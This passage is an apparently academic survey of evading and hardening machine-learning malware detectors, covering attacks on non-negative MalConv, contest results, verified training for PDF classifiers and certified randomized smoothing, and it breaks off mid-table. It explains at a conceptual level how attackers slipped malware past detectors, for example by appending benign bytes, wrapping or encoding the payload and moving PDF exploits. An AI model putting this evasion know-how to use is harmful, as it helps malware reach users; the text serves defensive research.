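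The 0.6% evasion rate is about six files, and in theory there should have been none. Fleshman and colleagues traced them to the padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data were smaller on average than benign ones, so they needed more padding, and both versions of MalConv learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Appended content replaces some of the padding, which removes some of that evidence.

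The files that evaded the constrained network were small and had needed this extra evidence to reach the threshold. They evaded detection only when the appended section made up half of the new file. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones, so the attack did not depend on making the file look benign.

This explanation is incomplete, because max-pooling ignores how often a pattern occurs. A single window full of padding gives a filter the same maximum as a thousand such windows, and a small file still has plenty of padding after doubling in size. The window where the original file ends may have mattered more. It contains both file content and padding, and appended bytes replace that padding. But even a short addition would change that window, so this does not explain why only large additions worked.

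Fleshman and colleagues propose keeping the padding symbol's eight numbers at zero throughout training, so that padding provides no evidence either way. They report no test of this fix, and it would not have stopped later attacks that evaded the constrained MalConv by other means.

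## How non-negative byte networks were evaded and repaired

When Fleshman and colleagues attacked their own constrained network, only 0.6% of the malicious files got past it, but outsiders did far better. In August 2019 the security company Endgame and two partners opened a contest in which participants had to get 50 malicious Windows files past three static detectors. The announcement, now published as Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, lists the detectors as MalConv, a non-negative version of MalConv with the same structure, and a boosted-tree model using EMBER features. All three were open source, so contestants could study them in full. A file earned one point for each detector it got past, as long as it still behaved like the original in a sandbox.

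### A perfect score

Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, report getting all 50 files past all three detectors. They first tested each kind of change separately. Appending random data mainly fooled the ordinary MalConv and worked best above 1 MB. Adding 10,000 or more text strings from benign programs strongly affected all three detectors. Both changes only add content, unlike overwriting header fields with values from benign programs, which got only six files through.

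For the full score, they put each malicious program inside a new, ordinary-looking program that releases it when run, and appended data from benign Windows files. This attack is only partly additive. The file still contains all of the malware's bytes but no longer begins with them, and the boosted trees' features now describe the wrapper's header and imports.

In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) later attacked two of the contest's models using a mixture of additions and edits to 5,000 other malicious files. Their evasion rate was 97.7% against the ordinary MalConv and 74.4% against the boosted trees. They did not attack the non-negative MalConv.

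Endgame had adjusted the thresholds so that every detector flagged all 50 original files, at the risk of more false alarms. Ceschin and colleagues ran the detectors on a fresh Windows installation and on files from MalShare, a public malware collection:

| Files flagged | MalConv | MalConv, non-negative | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs (448) | 71% | 88% | 0% |
| Windows libraries (2,422) | 56% | 81% | 0% |
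| Unpacked files from MalShare (about 150) | 65% | 55% | 67% |

The constrained network flagged a larger share of Windows' own programs than of the malware. Windows system files are not typical benign files, and the malware sample was small, but a detector that performs this poorly is still a weak test of the idea behind it.

### Benign bytes at the end of the file

A year later, Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a cleaner test of additive attacks in *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, because they only appended bytes to the original files. They trained a language model, a network that learns to predict the next symbol in a sequence, on 4,329 benign Windows programs and used it to generate benign-looking bytes. The attacker could try several times but learned only whether the detector flagged the file.

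The test used about 6,300 malicious files that all the detectors had flagged. It limited additions to 40% of a file's size. The targets included the two versions of MalConv and a deeper network designed by the antivirus company Avast. For comparison, Ebrahimi and colleagues also appended random bytes, sections of benign files, and byte sequences chosen because they lowered the detector's score. The last method needs access to the score itself.

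| Appended content | MalConv | MalConv, non-negative | Avast's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 12.3% | 0.7% | 34.0% |
| Sections of benign files | 39.4% | 96.0% | 36.6% |
| Sequences selected by score | 69.5% | 95.5% | 40.0% |
| Language model's bytes | 73.2% | 99.97% | 72.0% |

The constrained network was harder to fool with random bytes than the ordinary one, but much easier to fool with benign bytes, even though non-negative weights should prevent this kind of attack. An attacker didn't need the language model, since sections copied from benign programs worked on 96% of the files.

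### Which changes escape the guarantee

Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) argue in *MAL2GCN* that MalConv's embedding layer, the table that turns each byte into eight learned numbers, prevents the network from being monotone even if all the numbers in the table are non-negative. That is true of changes to existing bytes, which can move the score either way.

A classifier can resist appending even if its score is not monotone in the byte values. MalConv keeps only each filter's highest response, so appended bytes cannot lower the score as long as the original file's windows stay the same and the later layers have non-negative weights and a single output. This holds for any values in the embedding table.

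Three operations can affect the old windows.

Overwriting bytes in place can destroy the pattern that gave a filter its highest response. The embedding explanation is correct for the header changes in the contest, which were edits of this kind, but Ebrahimi and colleagues did not overwrite any bytes.

**Displacing padding.** Appended bytes replace padding, but this can explain very few of the successful attacks with benign content. Random bytes replace just as much padding, yet only 0.7% of the files evaded detection when random bytes were appended. That is close to the 0.6% in the original experiment, where Fleshman and colleagues attributed the few failures to the replaced padding.

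Inserted content or a wrapper can shift the malware into different windows, or push part of it past the roughly 2 MB that MalConv reads. This may have helped attackers in the contest, where the altered files were as large as 5 MB. But the limit cannot explain Ebrahimi and colleagues' results, because they added bytes at the end of the file, which doesn't move the malware.

### Two outputs instead of one

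That leaves the later layers. Ceschin and colleagues describe MalConv as ending in a softmax with one output for each class, and they describe the non-negative version as identical apart from its weights. A softmax converts the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, so a file's verdict depends on the difference between them. If the last layer computes a malicious output m and a benign output n from its inputs hⱼ, which appended bytes cannot lower, then

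m − n = Σ (aⱼ − cⱼ) hⱼ + constant

where all the weights aⱼ and cⱼ are zero or more. Their difference can still be negative. A pattern with aⱼ = 0 and cⱼ = 2 has the same effect as a weight of −2 in a network with one output. In fact, any set of weights can be written as a difference of non-negative ones, so the constraint on the last layer does nothing.

Suppose a file has a malicious output of 3 and a benign output of 1. The attacker appends a section with strong benign patterns, which raises the benign output to 6. The malicious output is still 3, but the difference has gone from 2 to −3.

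This fits the results well. Real benign content evades detection, but random bytes don't because they contain few benign patterns. It may also explain why the constrained network did worse than the ordinary one. With negative weights in its earlier layers, an ordinary network can learn to ignore benign patterns when malicious ones are present. Non-negative weights prevent this, so benign patterns always count in full.

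MalConv's developers later acknowledged such a fault in their own code. In the notes to FutureComputing4AI's *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (2020), they ask users to avoid its non-negative training option because it allows a softmax output, which is "technically incorrect". The warning concerns this later code, so it is strong circumstantial evidence, but not proof, that the model released for the contest had the same fault.

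The model that Fleshman and colleagues tested in 2018 probably did not have the fault. They attacked it with a method that fooled the ordinary MalConv 95% of the time, which would presumably have found any benign patterns that could lower the model's score. The released model therefore seems to differ from the published one. Its training data is also uncertain, because Ceschin and colleagues write that all the contest's models were trained on the EMBER 2018 collection, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues write that the non-negative network they attacked was trained on 2 million malicious files.

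The attacks of 2019 and 2020 thus show that an implementation can easily lose the guarantee without any visible effect on its accuracy, but they do not refute the argument for non-negative weights. A simple test would have caught the problem by appending benign files to detected malware and checking whether the score ever fell.

### From bytes to function calls

Kargarnovin and colleagues proposed a different repair, a detector called Mal2GCN that doesn't read raw bytes. It represents a program as a graph of functions, which are named blocks of code, linked by the calls between them. For each function, it counts how often the code uses each of 500 system calls and 500 text strings. Appended bytes don't change these counts, because no function refers to them.

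Two graph layers then combine each function's numbers with those of the functions it is linked to. Mal2GCN averages the results over all functions and passes the average to a small classifier. In the constrained version, all weights in the graph layers and the classifier are non-negative.

To test it, Kargarnovin and colleagues added benign-looking system calls and strings to a program's source code, in blocks that never run, and recompiled it. They made 2,000 variants this way.

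| Detector | Accuracy | Detection rate | Altered variants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.0% | 93.1% | 7.2% |
| MalConv, trained on altered malware | 95.7% | 94.3% | 35.7% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 90.5% | 84.4% | 0.1% |
| Mal2GCN | 97.4% | 97.2% | 40.1% |
| Mal2GCN, trained on altered malware | 98.2% | 97.8% | 75.2% |
| Mal2GCN, non-negative | 96.4% | 95.1% | 100% |

The constraint raised the share of malware missed from 2.8% to 4.9% for Mal2GCN, compared with 6.9% to 15.6% for MalConv. Both parts of Mal2GCN needed the constraint. The network detected 98.9% of the variants when only the graph layers were constrained and 8.6% when only the classifier was, which was fewer than with no constraint at all.

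Kargarnovin and colleagues trained the non-negative MalConv in this comparison themselves, and it failed almost completely. They offer a second explanation, which is more convincing than the one based on the embedding layer. Adding source code changes the compiled program throughout instead of only adding bytes, so many of the byte sequences that the network detects no longer exist. This attack would work even on a byte network with a single output.

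Mal2GCN's perfect result came from 2,000 variants of a single program, a tool that criminals use to hide malware from antivirus software. If a monotone detector flags the original, it must also flag every variant whose counts have only gone up. The experiment confirms that the constraint works as intended, but it is weak evidence of how many other malicious programs the detector would protect against.

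### New functions can still lower the score

Kargarnovin and colleagues promise robustness against code added inside the malware's existing functions. Their proof doesn't cover new functions because it assumes the graph is fixed. When the number of functions is fixed, raising any function's value raises the average, but adding a function changes the number being averaged and can lower the average.

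If the n functions of a program have values v₁ to vₙ for some feature, a new function with value u changes the average from A to

A′ = (nA + u) / (n + 1)

which is lower than A whenever u is less than A. Suppose a program has ten functions, one with a value of 10 and nine with a value of 0. The average is 1.0. Ten more functions with a value of 0 bring it down to 0.5, and they don't have to contain anything benign. The attacker only has to dilute the evidence.

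The graph layers have a similar weakness. They scale down a function's contribution as its number of links grows, so even a new call between two existing functions can lower the score. The experiments placed the added code inside existing functions and did not test either possibility.

Replacing the average with a sum or a maximum would solve the first problem, because adding a function could then never lower the result. Kaspersky's researchers had switched from averages to maximums in their behaviour model for the same reason. Kargarnovin and colleagues tried all three when tuning Mal2GCN and chose the average. A full repair would also have to remove the scaling in the graph layers, and its effect on accuracy is unknown.

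### The winning defence of 2020

Microsoft hosted the contest when it returned in 2020, and CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* describes a new track for defenders. A detector had to catch at least 90% of malware with a false positive rate of at most 1%, which excluded detectors like the previous year's byte networks. Attackers then tried to disguise 50 malicious files, seeing only yes/no verdicts.

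Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe the winner, their own system PEberus. It flags a file if any of its parts does:

- simple checks for signs of tampering, such as data in the gaps between sections, an unusually large amount of appended data, or duplicate sections
- four boosted-tree models on different selections of EMBER features, all without the easily altered header data
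- a monotone boosted-tree model on short byte patterns
- hand-written signatures of known malware families
- a memory of files already flagged, which catches later files that closely resemble them

The monotone model was trained on 22,000 files and counts patterns of three bytes with gaps between them. Quiring and colleagues used absolute counts because relative frequencies fall when the file grows. Unlike MalConv's windows, these patterns can start at any byte, so inserted content breaks only the few that span the insertion point. An alarm from any one part of the system is enough to flag a file, so the other parts cannot cancel a detection by the monotone model. The same is true of Incer and colleagues' hybrid.

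Of the working files that the five attackers submitted, 23% evaded PEberus, 58% evaded the second-placed defence and 94% evaded the organizers' EMBER model. An attack that added benign content at the end of the file or in a new section never succeeded against PEberus. However, Quiring and colleagues did not test PEberus's parts separately, and its check for large amounts of appended data may have stopped that attack before the monotone model had any influence.

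Another attacker added self-made digital signatures and got 18% of the files through. A signature is mostly appended data, with small changes to the header, so it should hardly lower the counts. The monotone model had therefore probably missed those files even before they were signed. Only one team, which included Ceschin and Botacin, got all 50 files past PEberus. They again put the malware inside a new program, but this time they encoded it so that its byte patterns no longer appeared in the file.

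## Verified training against chosen changes to PDF files

A monotone model gives no protection against attackers who remove or hide evidence, as the successful attackers of PEberus did. Other researchers therefore list the changes an attacker might make, including deletions, then try to prove that none of them alters the verdict on a given file. This list is the perturbation set, and a proof for a particular file and model is a certificate. In these terms, a monotone classifier's perturbation set contains every change that only raises feature values, and every file it flags automatically has a certificate.

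In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) chose several sets of changes to PDF files and trained neural networks to keep flagging malware under every change in those sets.

### Counting changed subtrees

The objects in a PDF refer to one another. A parser can follow these references from the root object and arrange the objects in a tree. One branch under the root may describe the pages and another the metadata. A malicious PDF often has an OpenAction branch, which makes the PDF reader run a script as soon as the file opens.

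The networks used the features of Hidost, an earlier detector by Šrndić and Laskov. Each feature is 1 if the tree contains a certain path, such as Root/OpenAction/JS, and 0 otherwise. The training files contained 3,514 different paths.

Chen and colleagues define the distance between two PDFs as the number of subtrees (branches directly under the root) that differ. Their data has 42 possible subtrees. Adding one page or a thousand changes only the Pages subtree, so the distance is one either way. Changes to that subtree can affect up to 1,195 features, whereas changes to the metadata subtree can affect at most four.

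They trained networks for five properties. A malicious PDF must stay flagged after an attacker

- deletes anything from one subtree
- inserts anything into one subtree
- deletes anything from two subtrees
- inserts anything into 41 subtrees
- inserts anything anywhere.

The attacker chooses the subtrees, and no test could try every possibility, since insertions into Pages alone allow up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of features. The sets also include PDFs that no longer work, such as those whose exploit the attacker has deleted. Chen and colleagues accept this because calling such a file malicious does no harm, provided that the network doesn't start flagging benign files.

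### A bound on the lowest score

Interval analysis finds a lower bound on the score without trying every combination of changes. It replaces each feature the attacker can change with a range of values and calculates the resulting output range of each unit in the network.

Take a network with three yes/no features, where s stands for a script that runs on opening and m₁ and m₂ stand for two metadata paths:

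h₁ = ReLU(2s + m₁)

h₂ = ReLU(m₁ + m₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

A malicious file with the script and no metadata scores 1.5. If an attacker can insert any metadata, s stays at 1, while m₁ and m₂ can be anything from 0 to 1. Then h₁ is between 2 and 3, and h₂ is between 0 and 2. Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is below the threshold, so the analysis does not prove that the file stays flagged.

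In fact the attacker cannot get the score that low. For h₁ to be at its lowest, m₁ must be 0, but for h₂ to be at its highest, m₁ must be 1. Chen and colleagues used symbolic interval analysis, which avoids this error by carrying formulas through the network instead of bare ranges:

(2 + m₁) − (m₁ + m₂) − 0.5 = 1.5 − m₂

This is never less than 0.5, so the file has a certificate. In a larger network, a ReLU unit may output zero for some of the attacker's choices but not others. The analysis then encloses the unit's output between two straight lines, which loosens the bound again. A successful proof still rules out every change in the set, but a proof can fail because the bound is loose, even when no attack exists.

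### Putting the bound into training

Ordinary training minimizes the loss ℓ on the training files. Verified training adds the worst loss that the attacker could cause:

L = ℓ(x) + max ℓ(x′)

where the maximum runs over all altered versions x′ of the file x in the perturbation set. Since nobody can compute this maximum exactly, training uses the loss at the lower bound on the score instead. With the logistic loss, the file in the example contributes 0.20 for its actual score of 1.5 and 0.47 for the bound of 0.5. The bound depends on the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve it, for example by reducing the weight of m₂.

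Training can also make the bounds more accurate. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in experiments on images that even simple interval bounds, which are often very loose for ordinary networks, can become tight when a network is trained with them.

For insertions into one subtree, each of the 6,867 malicious training files needs 42 bounds, one for each subtree. Training took 102 minutes, compared with less than a minute for an ordinary network. For insertions anywhere, each file needs only one bound, and training took six minutes.

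### Certificates and false alarms

The last four columns of the table show the share of about 3,400 malicious test files for which the analysis proved that the verdict would hold. The results for insertions into 41 subtrees were almost identical to those for insertions anywhere.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Deletion, one subtree | Deletion, two subtrees | Insertion, one subtree | Insertion anywhere |
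|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95% | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Network trained on altered malware | 99.92% | 0.15% | 98.5% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees (100) | 99.04% | 1.78% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Verified for deletion, one subtree | 99.84% | 0.33% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Verified for deletion, two subtrees | 99.54% | 1.04% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
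| Verified for insertion, one subtree | 99.72% | 0.59% | 46.4% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Verified for insertion, 41 subtrees | 98.96% | 2.30% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 92.2% | 99.9% |
| Verified for insertion anywhere | 99.14% | 1.93% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 91.9% | 99.2% |
| Verified for one deletion and one insertion | 99.74% | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% |
| The same plus insertion anywhere | 99.15% | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

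When the attacker could insert content anywhere, verified training and monotone trees both guaranteed detection of roughly 99% of the malware, with false positive rates of nearly 2%. The advantage of verified training is that it can also cover deletions.

Some of the percentages understate the protection. A file that stays flagged after insertions anywhere must also stay flagged after insertions into one subtree, so the network verified for insertion anywhere protects at least 99.2% of files in both cases, even though the analysis proved only 91.9% for one subtree.

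The monotone trees' poor results on deletion are also partly misleading. The attacker may delete the subtree that contains the exploit, in which case classifying the remaining file as benign is correct. A network that still flags 99% of the files whichever subtree the attacker deletes probably recognizes many of them by something other than the exploit.

Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler defence against insertions into one subtree. It deletes each subtree in turn and flags the file if any of the resulting versions looks malicious, since one of them will lack whatever the attacker inserted. This detector had a false positive rate of 0.26%, less than half that of the network verified for the same property. They report certificates for 99.97% of the malware, which is the detection rate on unaltered files. This somewhat overstates what is proven, because a proof requires the version without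 the altered subtree to look malicious, and the detector may have flagged the original file because of a different version.

### Attackers who ignore the perturbation set

Real attackers can make changes outside the perturbation set. Chen and colleagues let an attacker with full knowledge of the networks change any features. The attacker could make almost every malicious feature list look benign, although the network verified for one deletion and one insertion still flagged 7% of them. But these changes usually broke the malware. When the researchers turned 495 of the altered feature lists for each network back into PDFs, only about 6% on average evaded detection and still worked.

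A more realistic attack mutated actual PDFs by inserting, deleting and replacing objects. The attacker saw the detector's scores, kept the most promising variants and checked in a sandbox that they were still malicious. The attack got every file past the ordinary network with at most two mutations per file, and past the network verified for one deletion and one insertion with up to 43. It was ineffective against the monotone trees and against the network that was also verified for insertion anywhere.

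Chen and colleagues then adapted the attack to each defence. Against the monotone trees, it moved the exploit to another place from which a PDF can start a script, such as from OpenAction to a page's action. A single move was enough for 70% of the files to evade detection, and none needed more than ten feature changes. Moving an exploit turns one feature off and another on, so monotonicity doesn't protect against it. Merging all the places that can start a script into one feature, much as Incer and colleagues merged static and dynamic imports, would probably have stopped this attack.

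The paper argues that the network verified for one deletion and one insertion is safe from such moves. The certificates don't establish this, because each covers a deletion alone or an insertion alone, and a move combines the two.

The attack used both moves and changes spread over many subtrees against the network with all three properties. After three weeks, 56% of the files had evaded detection and the search had stopped making progress. This was the best result of any model against the adaptive attacks, but a better search might have evaded the network more often.

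The perturbation sets all start from a malicious file, so none of them covers an attacker who adds malicious code to a benign PDF. When Chen and colleagues did this with code from 250 malicious files, the network with all three properties detected 51% of the resulting files and the monotone trees detected 49%. The ordinary network and the one verified for one deletion and one insertion detected none.

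### Why the PDF results look so good

The monotone trees were 99% accurate on PDFs, while Incer and colleagues' monotone detector found only 62% of malicious Windows programs. Much of this difference probably comes from the data. The PDFs came from Contagio, a public collection of about 20,000 files, while Incer and colleagues used a stream of over a million programs, tested in order of date.

Issakhani, Victor and colleagues, in *PDF Malware Detection based on Stacking Learning*, extracted 28 features from each Contagio file and found that 44% of the entries were duplicates. With so many near-copies, some test files will closely resemble training files. The researchers also found that more than 74% of the malicious files had both JavaScript and an OpenAction, compared with 0.07% of the benign ones. Few benign files can therefore contain everything that a malicious file does, so making a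 model monotone should reduce its accuracy only slightly.

Even on this easy collection, monotonicity increased false positives. The ordinary network flagged about two of the 2,698 benign test files, and the monotone trees flagged about 48.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, tested a verified network that Chen and colleagues had released. Its accuracy and false positive rate on Contagio match those of the network with all three properties. On a later collection of 21,000 malicious and 24,000 benign PDFs, it detected 97% of the malware but flagged 25% of the benign files. Liu and colleagues blame the false positives on changes in ordinary PDFs over time and a training method that overemphasizes catching altered malware. They did not run the ordinary network on the same files, so it is unclear how much of the increase in false positives came from verified training.

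### Guarantees for every input

A certificate from interval analysis is local, meaning that it covers one file and its altered versions. If 99% of the test files have certificates, a new kind of malware may still have far fewer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore trained classifiers with global guarantees, which hold for every possible input. Monotonicity is one such guarantee, and they added several others:

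- **Stability:** changing a given feature by any amount moves the score by at most a constant c.
- **High confidence:** if the classifier considers an item at least 98% likely to be malicious, changing a feature that is cheap to change cannot make it look benign.
- **Redundancy:** to overturn such a confident verdict, an attacker must change cheap features in at least two different groups.
- **Small neighbourhood:** changing all features slightly moves the score only slightly.

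The experiments covered websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, spam accounts on Twitter and spam links, but no malware files. The classifiers are sets of rules. Each rule adds a number to the score if certain features are below certain thresholds. Any set of decision trees can be written this way.

Training alternates between adding a tree and repairing the result:

1. A solver searches all possible inputs for a pair that violates one of the properties. This is feasible because the rules have a limited number of thresholds, and all inputs that satisfy the same rules get the same score.
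2. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the classifier has the property.
3. Otherwise, the pair becomes a constraint on the numbers that the rules add. Training adjusts the classifier under all the constraints collected so far, and the search starts again.

In the paper's example, a mining detector should give a website a higher, more suspicious score when it uses more web workers, which are background processes in the browser. The solver finds that a site with three workers scores lower than an otherwise identical site with one. The new constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂, where R₁ is the score of the site with one worker and R₂ is the score of the site with three. It corrects every pair of sites that satisfy the same rules as these two.

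For spam accounts, the properties had the following costs:

| Classifier | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Non-negative network | 78.3% | 2.5% |
| Rules, monotone | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Rules, stable | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| Rules, high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Rules, redundant | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Rules, small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
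| Rules, all five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |

A defender who needs only monotonicity is better off with XGBoost's built-in constraint, which detected more spam accounts than the rules did, with fewer false alarms. It also trains much faster. The rules took a median of 29 hours to train on spam accounts and three days on spam links, while ordinary boosted trees took about a minute. Training the rules can also fail to produce a classifier, although it succeeded for all the properties tested.

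Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks to satisfy local versions of the same properties. On spam links, attacks revealed violations in all of these networks.

A guarantee for all inputs can still be weak. The stable classifiers for spam accounts and links had c = 8. With the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, changing one easily changed feature could lower an item's estimated probability of being malicious from 99.97% to 50%. Lowering c to 2 for spam accounts reduced the detection rate from 86.0% to 83.3% and raised the false positive rate from 2.1% to 2.9%.

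### Choosing the perturbation set

A perturbation set should at least cover the changes that are cheap for an attacker, and prices are one way to identify them. In 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for accounts listed with longer names. Chen and colleagues therefore treated name length as cheap to change only among lengths of five characters or more.

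By this standard, insertion into a single subtree is too narrow a set of changes for PDFs, because an attacker who adds pages can also add metadata with almost no extra effort. The network verified for one deletion and one insertion had no certificates against insertions anywhere in the file, and an attack on its features with that freedom always succeeded. The set should also include moving an exploit, which took only one mutation.

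The defender must also be able to bound the effect of these changes tightly. Inserted pages can switch on at most 1,195 of Hidost's yes/no features, leaving the network thousands of others to rely on. With PDFrate's features, the same pages could raise the page count to the largest number the software can store and change many other counts. Training against a set of changes much larger than attackers can really make also lowers accuracy unnecessarily. The deletion properties, for instance, require a network to flag PDFs that have lost their exploit.

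Finally, the changes must leave enough useful evidence intact. If an attacker could insert and delete anything, any PDF could become any other, and only a detector that gave every file the same verdict would be robust. Ignoring every feature that an attacker can easily change also reduces detection. Without four such features, boosted trees detected only 79.9% of spam links. The rules with the high-confidence property used those features and detected 97.6%, though their false positive rate was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary boosted trees. The rules could use these features because the property only limits how far changing them can lower a confident score.

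Counting subtrees works because a PDF can be parsed into a tree. For a detector that reads raw bytes, the defender has to define the set of changes in terms of bytes, for example by limiting the number of edits.

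## Randomly deleting bytes to certify a limited number of edits

A simple way to measure changes to raw bytes is edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. The perturbation set then contains every file within, for example, 128 edits of the original. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculate in *RS-Del* that checking every file within 128 edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries to the detector. Their method needs a few thousand because it uses randomized smoothing.

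### From noisy images to shortened files

Smoothing means classifying many altered copies of an input and taking a vote among the results. In randomized smoothing, the alterations are random. Researchers first used it to certify image classifiers, adding a little noise to every pixel of each copy. If an attacker changes an image slightly, its noisy copies still look much like those of the original, so the vote cannot change much. Even for images, the certificates cover only small changes. Huang and colleagues cite a classifier that provably classifies 71% of test images correctly when the total change is at most half the brightness range of a single pixel.

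Noise of this kind does not suit executables, because bytes are codes and adding 0.07 to one produces nothing meaningful. Noise also leaves the input's length unchanged, whereas attackers often make files longer. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts all the others, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier detector of theirs that makes copies of a file and replaces random bytes in them with a placeholder. This avoids meaningless byte values, but each copy is still as long as the original file.

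RS-Del deletes random bytes instead:

1. Delete each byte of the file with probability p, independently of the others, and join up the rest.
2. Make 1,000 such copies and let an ordinary classifier label each one.
3. Flag the file if the share of "malicious" votes reaches a threshold, normally one half.
4. Make another 4,000 copies and use their votes to calculate a lower bound on the true vote share for the verdict, with 95% confidence.
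5. Convert this bound into a number of edits that cannot change the verdict. If the bound is below the threshold, abstain.

The lower bound is necessary because the true vote share depends on every possible combination of deletions, and there are far too many to try. The certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty. The method works with any classifier, but the classifier should be trained on shortened files, since those trained on complete files generally do badly on them.

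### Why deletion protects against insertion

Let μ be the share of copies of a malicious file that the classifier labels malicious. Suppose an attacker inserts r bytes. A copy of the altered file contains none of them with probability pʳ. What remains in such a copy comes entirely from the original file, with each original byte deleted with probability p as before. These copies therefore get the malicious label as often as copies of the original do. Even if all other copies vote "benign", the new share μ′ satisfies

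μ′ ≥ pʳμ

Now suppose the attacker deletes d bytes instead. A copy of the original loses those same d bytes by chance with probability pᵈ, and then it looks exactly like a copy of the altered file. In the worst case, all the benign votes on the original came from these copies, so

μ′ ≥ (μ − 1 + pᵈ) / pᵈ

A substitution is a deletion followed by an insertion. For i insertions, d deletions and s substitutions, the two arguments combine to give

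μ′ ≥ pⁱ⁻ᵈ (μ − 1 + pᵈ⁺ˢ)

The paper has the same formula with insertions and deletions swapped, because it counts edits from the altered file back to the original.

Huang and colleagues prove this using the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of bytes that appears in both files in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For example, the longest common subsequence of ABCD and AXCD is ACD. Let n and n′ be the lengths of the original and altered files, and l the length of their longest common subsequence.

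Take any selection of k bytes from the common subsequence. Random deletion leaves exactly this selection with probability pⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ in the original, and the same expression with n′ in place of n gives the probability for the altered file. The second probability is pⁿ′⁻ⁿ times the first, whichever selection we take. Copies of the original that contain only common bytes have a total probability of pⁿ⁻ˡ, so they account for a malicious vote share of at least μ − 1 + pⁿ⁻ˡ. Multiplying by the ratio gives

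μ′ ≥ pⁿ′⁻ⁿ (μ − 1 + pⁿ⁻ˡ)

Since n′ − n = i − d and n − l = d + s, this is the formula above. The proof uses nothing about the classifier except its vote share on the original file.

If the attacker may mix all three kinds of edit, r substitutions do the most damage. With a threshold t, the file stays flagged as long as

r ≤ log(1 + t − μ) / log p for any r edits

r ≤ log(t / μ) / log p for r insertions

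### No more than 138 bytes

In the experiments, p = 0.995, which deletes all but one byte in 200, gave the best compromise between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the vote is unanimous (μ = 1) and the threshold is one half. Both conditions then become 0.995ʳ ≥ 0.5, which holds up to r = 138. The certificate therefore covers at most 138 edits, whatever the size of the file. If the vote share is 90%, it covers 117 insertions or 101 edits of any kind.

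A better proof could not raise the limit of 138, because even a unanimous vote on the original file cannot rule out a classifier that 139 insertions would fool. For example, a classifier might label every copy malicious unless it contains a certain byte value that the original file lacks. It would label every copy of the original malicious. But if an attacker inserted that byte 139 times, slightly more than half of the copies would contain it, and the file would pass.

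A defender can certify more edits by deleting more bytes, but certifying r insertions with a majority threshold means keeping only about 0.69/r of the bytes. Certifying against the 10,000 bytes that Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended would leave about 17 bytes in each copy of a 250 KB file. Certifying against an attacker who doubles the file's size would leave, on average, less than one original byte per copy. Monotone classifiers have no such limit, provided that added content cannot lower their features.

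### A lower threshold for malware

The defender can also flag a file when fewer copies look malicious. At a 5% threshold, for example, a unanimous vote certifies 597 edits instead of 138. If nothing else changed, the lower threshold would cause many more false alarms, because one suspicious copy in 20 would be enough to flag a benign file.

Huang and colleagues kept the false positive rate at 0.5% by making the underlying classifier stricter about calling a copy malicious. The share of malware missed hardly changed:

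| Votes needed to flag a file | Largest possible certificate | Median for malicious files | Median for benign files | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 137 | 137 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 459 | 455 | 20 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 597 | 578 | 10 | 6.6% |
| 1% | 918 | 582 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 1,057 | 506 | 0 | 6.9% |

Benign files lose nearly all their protection, so a few edits might get a benign file flagged, but attackers seldom want that. Malware also gets fewer malicious votes from the stricter classifier, which is why the median for malicious files stops growing at a threshold of about 1%.

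Those medians cover any kind of edit. If the attacker only inserts bytes, a vote share below 100% reduces the certified number less. At a threshold of 0.5%, a certificate for 506 edits implies a vote share of about 93%, which is enough to certify about 1,040 insertions. That is still a tenth of the number of bytes Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended.

### MalConv with most of the file missing

Huang and colleagues used MalConv as the underlying classifier and tested it on two collections of Windows programs. Sleipnir2 has about 70,000 files. Its malware comes from a public repository and its benign files from a single Windows 7 installation with over 300 software packages. VTFeed has about 278,000 files, sampled from VirusTotal's live feed over two weeks in 2020. A VTFeed file counted as malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did. VTFeed excludes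 files in between, which makes the task easier.

The false positive rate was 0.5% throughout, and the threshold was one half:

| Data | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none |
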